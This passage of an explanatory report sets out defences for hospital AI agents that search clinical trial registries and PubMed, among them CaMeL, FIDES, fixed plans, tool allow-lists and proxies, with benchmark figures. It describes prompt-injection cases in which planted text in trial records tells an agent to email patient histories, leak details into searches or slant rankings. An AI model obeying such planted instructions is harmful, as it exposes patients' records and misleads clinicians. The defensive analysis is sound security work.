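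All these models now have successors, so a hospital choosing a model should look for newer results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.2 has a section on prompt injection in agents, according to the contents list in Mowshowitz (2026), *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The most useful figures would come from tests in which the agent reads tool results, and would include the number of attempts.

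### The case for imperfect defences

Defenders can reasonably argue that a measure doesn't have to stop every attack to be worthwhile. In the earlier rare-disease example, 90% of searches delivered the planted text to the model and 18% ended in an obeyed instruction. Suppose a better-trained model follows only 4% of planted instructions instead of 20%, and a filter catches 75% of them first. If the two defences fail independently, the rate falls to 0.9%:

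0.90 × 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.009

In 100 searches, the expected number of obeyed instructions would drop from 18 to about one. That is a large benefit, even though the chance that the agent would obey at least one would still be about 60% if the searches were independent.

However, the defences may not fail independently. A sentence that looks like an ordinary criterion could get past both the filter and the model's training for the same reason. In the worst case, the filter would catch only instructions that the model would have ignored anyway, and the rate would be 3.6%, the same as without the filter.

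Even a defence that attackers can evade may make their attacks less effective. In Zhou and colleagues' test, commands designed to avoid detection raised DeepSeek's average score to 8.11, while the original attack raised it to 10.00 when there was no defence. Many real attackers also put in less effort than researchers do. The hidden prompts in the 18 manuscripts Lin examined were often nearly identical, so a filter for known phrases should catch most copies.

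Luo and colleagues cite an argument that agents may always be susceptible to prompt injection. If so, the benefit of a filter or a better-trained model depends on what the agent can do when both fail. A 0.9% failure rate might be acceptable if the coordinator checks the trial list and the agent can't send anything out, but it would be much harder to accept if the agent could email patient records.

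## How can a literature agent be built so that an obeyed instruction does little harm?

Filters and better-trained models can make it rare for an agent to obey an injected instruction, but a hospital that runs thousands of searches should still expect a few cases. Its developers can reduce the harm by limiting what the agent can do after it reads untrusted text. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) state in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable safety guarantees with current language models, so each of their designs restricts what the agent can do.

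### One model plans and another reads

The dual-model pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, splits the agent in two. A privileged model plans the work and calls the tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. Ordinary software, known as the orchestrator, passes data between them. Part of the coordinator's request might run like this:

1. The privileged model calls `get_trial_details`.
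2. The orchestrator stores the record as `$TRIAL1` and gives the privileged model only that name.
3. The privileged model has the quarantined model list the exclusion criteria in `$TRIAL1`. The orchestrator stores the list as `$CRITERIA1`.
4. The privileged model writes an answer with `$CRITERIA1` as a placeholder, and the orchestrator inserts the list before the coordinator sees it.

If the record contains an instruction to email the patient's history, only the quarantined model reads it. That model may try to obey, but it has no email tool, even if the privileged model has one.

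CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes this further. Its privileged model writes the whole plan as a program in restricted Python, and an interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. The interpreter also tags each value with its source and who may read it, according to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which describes a successor that checks plans before they run. Before each tool call, a policy checks the arguments and their tags, then allows or refuses the call.

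In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on teams of agents. They adapted AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated email, banking, travel and chat applications, and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% succeeded when every agent used it. The reduction varied widely between models. The success rate against GPT-4.1 fell from 36.1% to 0.5%, while GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL.

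CaMeL also lowered the completion rate on a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most failures happened because the agent had committed to a plan before it saw the data.

All the attacks that still succeeded passed from one agent to another. The first agent copied text from a tool result into its request to a second agent, which treated the whole request as the user's words. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data through separate channels. After that change no attack succeeded, but scores on the maintenance tasks fell by about three more points. A hospital that divides its work between two agents needs the same separation.

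The dual-model split stops unplanned tool calls, but a planned call can still carry the wrong content. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a formal example in which the quarantined model reads a user's private notes and an attacker's email, then drafts a reply that is sent to the attacker as planned. An instruction in the email makes the model quote the notes in that reply, which leaks them. The coordinator would face the same risk if one quarantined call read both the patient's record and a sponsor's text, and its output went into a search.

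### Labels that follow the data

CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, in which software labels data and checks the labels before releasing any of it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, Microsoft's version. Each piece of data has one label for who may read it and another for whether it comes from a trusted source. Combined data takes the stricter label. For example, if Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev another, only Ben and Carla may read a text based on both.

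For the coordinator, the patient's record would be labeled "hospital staff only", and a trial record would be labeled public but untrusted. Any query the model writes after reading both would carry both labels. Because NCBI isn't a permitted reader, the software would block the query from going to PubMed, whether or not the model had obeyed a planted instruction.

This simple form of the rule would also block the coordinator's legitimate searches, because the agent opens the patient's record first. FIDES can avoid the problem by storing restricted data in a variable, so that the planning model's context keeps its less restrictive label. A separate model can then read the variable and return an answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no. A policy may allow such an answer even when it is derived from untrusted text, because a single yes or no can hardly carry an instruction.

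Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo. After they removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged, an ordinary agent had obeyed 152 injections and FIDES had obeyed 21 with its policy checks turned off. With the checks on, neither obeyed any. The table gives the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

| Setting | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks |
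|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES therefore completed about 50% of tasks on average, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. That is a large drop, though it was smaller with a better model. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES's lead over an ordinary agent with the same checks grew from 8 to 16 points.

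The count of zero excludes attacks that changed only the wording of an answer, which Costa and colleagues did not treat as real injections. They acknowledge that one email could make the quarantined model return an empty summary. For the coordinator, a planted sentence that changed a trial's summary could be the most harmful kind of attack, and labels would not stop it.

Labels can also miss indirect leaks. For example, an agent might search for platinum resistance only when a patient has already had platinum therapy. The query contains no text from the record, but anyone who sees it can guess the patient's history.

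The software also has to keep every value correctly labeled as trusted or untrusted. In a worked example from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a quarantined model extracts an address from an email, and the address keeps its untrusted label in the outgoing message. Peters-Gill and colleagues relay a criticism that CaMeL's interpreter can leave a value marked as trusted even when an untrusted condition determined it.

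### A plan made before any record is read

A fixed plan is simpler because it needs only one model. The agent lists its tool calls before it reads any outside text, and software refuses every other call. The coordinator's plan might contain one registry search, three calls for trial details and a few PubMed calls. If the agent later read an instruction to open a web page, the software would refuse that call because it isn't in the plan.

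Retrieved text can still change what goes into the planned calls. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that plans to read today's calendar and email it to the user's boss. Text in a calendar entry can rewrite the message but can't change the recipient. In the coordinator's session, a planted sentence could put the patient's history into the PubMed search that the agent had planned. A fixed plan therefore doesn't protect the record if the same model reads both the record and the trials.

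It also works best when the user has decided most of what the agent should do. *AutoDojo* (2026) sorts requests into those that specify everything, those that leave details such as a recipient to outside content, and those that leave the action itself open. The defences were less effective when requests left more open. The coordinator's request is in the second group because the steps are predictable but the NCT numbers and drug names come from the registry.

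False data is a problem for all three designs. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that supplied false data instead of commands. They succeeded 49.1% of the time against an undefended agent, 40.7% with a fixed plan, 25.0% with the dual-model part of CaMeL, and 23.1% when CaMeL also tracked data. Some of the successes in the last test came from a bug in CaMeL that dropped the untrusted label when the quarantined model extracted a value. Fixing the bug might lower the rate, but the quarantined model could still extract a wrong value.

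To limit how far such errors spread, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest having a separate model call read each document and fill in a fixed form, and having ordinary software combine the forms. In their example of résumé screening, an applicant could still use hidden text to raise their own score but not to lower anyone else's. The same method suits a list of trials.

### Controls outside the model

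A hospital can further limit any of these designs, or an ordinary agent. The NSA recommends grouping tools by the sensitivity of their data. Tools for public datasets can go together, but an organisation should keep tools that handle health records separate and control access to them. The coordinator should therefore not have the record server and the two search servers in the same session. OpenAI's developer guide similarly advises doing public research and private work in separate stages.

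The literature session also needs an allow-list of tools. The PubMed and Clinical Trials connectors together offer 13 tools, and the coordinator's request used five. The hospital should write the list itself rather than let a model choose the tools. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence in which the model selects its tools at the start. The defence cut GPT-4o's completion rate on open-ended tasks from 53% to 8%, because the model often left out tools that it needed later.

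For private data, the NSA prefers an MCP server that the organisation runs locally. The hospital can also pin a local server to one reviewed version, so that updates don't install automatically. With pinning, a user of the Postmark email package described earlier would have stayed on the safe version until someone reviewed the malicious one. A hospital can't pin a remote connector, because the operator controls the code.

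Pinning a tool to one version also preserves that version's flaws. One tool for testing MCP servers let attackers run their own code until version 0.14.1, and anyone who had pinned an earlier version would have kept that flaw. The NSA therefore recommends an inventory of all MCP tools with their versions, patch history and known problems.

An outgoing proxy controls where data can go. The NSA recommends one that permits only specific addresses and access methods. The hospital could allow NCBI's E-utilities and the registry's API v2 and refuse everything else, which would stop a tool from sending data to a planted address. The proxy has to decrypt traffic before it can check a full address, because encryption hides everything but the site's name. The coordinator's browser may also load images from the agent's answer, so the application should either block them or send those requests through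 the proxy too.

The proxy would still let a patient's name through in a PubMed query, because PubMed is a permitted destination. The hospital therefore needs to check the query itself. The NSA advises testing every argument against a schema, an expected range and the intended use. It is easier to allow only listed terms, such as known disease terms, drug names and cities, than to recognise private details.

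An agent should ask people to approve calls only where their judgement is likely to help. *Trident* (2026) describes a system in which each request for approval shows the exact call, with untrusted text quoted and labelled, and each approval lets the call run only once. This is much safer than the permanent approvals many users grant.

Finally, the NSA recommends logging every tool call with its exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of the result. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes. ClinicalTrials.gov keeps a public history of each trial record, so an investigator could use the date of a call to find the version the agent read. The logs may include patient details, so they need the same protection as patient records.

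### A clinical research system with indirect data access

*Coding-Free and Privacy-Preserving Agentic Framework for Data-Driven Clinical Research* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) presents CARIS, a system that combines PubMed and patient data through MCP. CARIS plans a study, searches the literature, selects patients from a clinical database, drafts the ethics documents, trains prediction models and writes a report. The researcher types requests and sees the outputs but can't open the files or databases.

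CARIS searches PubMed for keywords about the patients, input data, method and outcome, then removes incomplete records with fixed rules. A model makes a yes-or-no judgement on each remaining paper and scores its similarity to the planned study on four scales, using only the values 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. These limited outputs leave little room for an instruction to pass through, although the model also writes a short free-text reason for each score.

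Kim and colleagues tested CARIS on three public datasets, one of them synthetic. CARIS completed the research plans and ethics documents within four rounds of revision. The final reports contained 96% of the required items according to an AI judge and 82% according to a human evaluator.

The paper's main text reports no test of prompt injection, and the system's tool list gives some reason for concern. The same planning agent can search PubMed and run database queries on patient data, so indirect access keeps the data from the researcher but not from a model that reads untrusted abstracts. All the agents also have tools that can read files, switch the model provider or set its API key.

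CARIS could be made safer with little loss of function. The literature search could run in its own session and pass on only PMIDs and scores. An allow-list could exclude the tools for changing the provider, which neither a literature search nor a database query needs.

### The coordinator's search, rebuilt

The hospital can combine these ideas by splitting the coordinator's request into two sessions. The first reduces the patient's record to a short form:

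```json
{
  "condition": "metastatic breast cancer",
  "age": 58,
  "sex": "female",
  "mutation": "BRCA1",
  "prior_platinum": "no",
  "city": "Boston"
}
```

Each value is a number or comes from a fixed list. The form has no field for a name, a record number or notes. The whole process has seven steps:

1. A model with access only to a local record server fills in the form. Ordinary software rejects any value that isn't on the lists.
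2. The coordinator checks the form against the record, and the session ends.
3. A second session starts with the coordinator's question and the form. The software passes the form as data, separately from the instructions. A planning model then writes the plan.
4. The hospital's registry server returns typed fields, including the NCT number, phase and recruitment status. It stores the sponsor's free text under a placeholder that the planning model can't open.
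5. A quarantined model reads the eligibility text of one trial at a time and answers fixed questions. For example, it states whether the trial excludes patients with prior platinum therapy, and can answer "yes", "no", "under some conditions" or "not stated".
6. Ordinary software compares these answers with the form and sorts the trials by a fixed rule. It shows the coordinator each answer beside the sentence that supports it.
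7. For the PubMed search, the quarantined model matches each trial's drug to a MeSH heading, which the planning model uses as its query. The quarantined model then summarises each abstract separately, and the software displays the summaries as plain text.

Step 7 lets the agent find PARP inhibitors, as it did in the original session, without passing on the sponsor's wording. A very new drug may have no suitable heading, so the coordinator would have to approve the drug's name before the agent searches for it.

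The quarantined model never receives the patient's form. The registry search needs only the condition, mutation, city and recruitment status, so the patient's age and past treatments can stay inside the hospital. The software can then use them to filter the results.

The hospital could also reverse the order. One session would collect every recruiting breast cancer trial near Boston, without using any patient's details. A second session, with no outgoing tools, would compare those trials with the record. The search would then reveal almost nothing about the patient, which is an advantage for someone with a rare disease. But the second session would contain both the full record and the sponsors' text, so the hospital would have to prevent that session from writing to the record.

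### What happens to the three harms?

The table applies the two-session design to the harms described earlier: writing or sending something harmful, leaking the patient's details, and slanting the answer.

| Harm | Result | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The agent emails the patient's summary or adds a false note to the record | Blocked, because the literature session has no tool that can write or send | The coordinator could copy misleading text into an email or note |
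| The agent puts the patient's name and history in a search | Blocked, because neither is in the literature session | The search terms still reach the database operators and could identify someone with a rare disease |
| A planted trial record removes competing trials or lowers their rank | Blocked within the ranking, because the model reads each trial separately | Errors in the fixed rule itself |
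| A planted trial record makes its own trial look suitable | Reduced, because the coordinator can see the supporting sentence | A sentence quoted out of context, or an exclusion that the model leaves out |
| A planted abstract slants the summary of the evidence | Reduced if each summary stays separate | A misleading summary of that paper |

The first two harms no longer depend on whether the model obeys an injected instruction. This protection lasts only while the hospital leaves the sessions unchanged. If someone adds an email connector to the literature session, the planning model still won't read the sponsor's text, but an outgoing message may include that text.

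A slanted summary is much harder to prevent. The coordinator wants to know what the evidence shows as a whole, so someone has to weigh the papers against one another. If a model writes the synthesis from separate summaries, one manipulated summary can influence its account of all the others. The software could instead produce a table with each trial's design, number of patients and main result. This would confine the damage to the manipulated paper's row but leave the coordinator to weigh the trials.

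None of these measures would detect a false finding in an otherwise ordinary abstract, so the hospital still needs separate checks for retractions and supporting evidence.

### What the safer design costs

Eligibility criteria don't always fit the form. A trial might accept patients who have had platinum therapy, as long as their cancer did not progress within six months of the last dose. A yes-or-no field would lose that condition. More fields would help, but a sponsor can always write a rule that the form doesn't cover, such as one that depends on the investigator's opinion. The form therefore allows the answer "under some conditions", which sends the trial to the coordinator. If half the trials go to the coordinator, the agent saves little work.

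Approvals also take time, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. A coordinator who screened 30 patients a day and had to approve all nine calls for each would face 270 requests. Checking only the form and any unusual drug names might reduce that to 30 to 60, which is still a lot. The form check matters more than the drug name check because an error in the form would affect every later step.

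The greatest cost is in open-ended research, where each search depends on what the last one found. A systematic reviewer may read that a drug has an older name, search for that name, and then follow a side effect mentioned in the results. Nobody could write that plan in advance. Li and colleagues designed 60 open-ended tasks, none of them medical, to test this kind of work. These are their results with GPT-4o:

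| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| DRIFT, which makes a plan and checks any departure from it | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| Progent, which adjusts the agent's tool permissions as it works | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed no tasks, and the result was the same with the three other models in the main comparison. By contrast, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require a change of plan, so the results for CaMeL and FIDES on that benchmark probably overstate how useful they would be for an open-ended review.

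The system in *Trident* tries to allow new plans while limiting a stranger's influence over them. The planning model can ask about untrusted text, but the answer must come from a closed list. Software counts how much information each answer could carry. A yes-or-no answer counts as one bit, and choosing one drug from a list of 127, or none, counts as seven. If the total is limited to *b* bits, an attacker can steer the agent into at most 2ᵇ different sequences of actions. *Trident* gives a computer-checked proof of this limit, under stated assumptions about the software around the models.

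With 10 bits, the limit is 1,024 sequences. But a reviewer who screened 50 abstracts with one yes-or-no question each would need 50 bits, which allows more than a quadrillion sequences, so the limit would mean very little in practice. A second guarantee would still hold, because every call must also pass a fixed policy that the administrator wrote in advance.

On 45 new tasks that depend on retrieved content, the system completed 54% to 74% under attack, depending on the model. This completion rate is much more encouraging than CaMeL's zero, although CaMeL was tested on a different set of tasks. No tested attack succeeded when a person could review tool calls. However, the test didn't involve medical literature, and it counted an attack as successful only if the agent made a call that the user had not intended, so a slanted literature review would not have counted.

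For now, a reviewer with no private data may be better off with an ordinary agent in a session limited to the public databases. The agent could follow new leads freely and an attacker would find little to steal, but the reviewer would still have to check the papers behind the conclusions. A coordinator who works with a patient's record has private data to protect and a more predictable task, so the stricter design makes more sense there.
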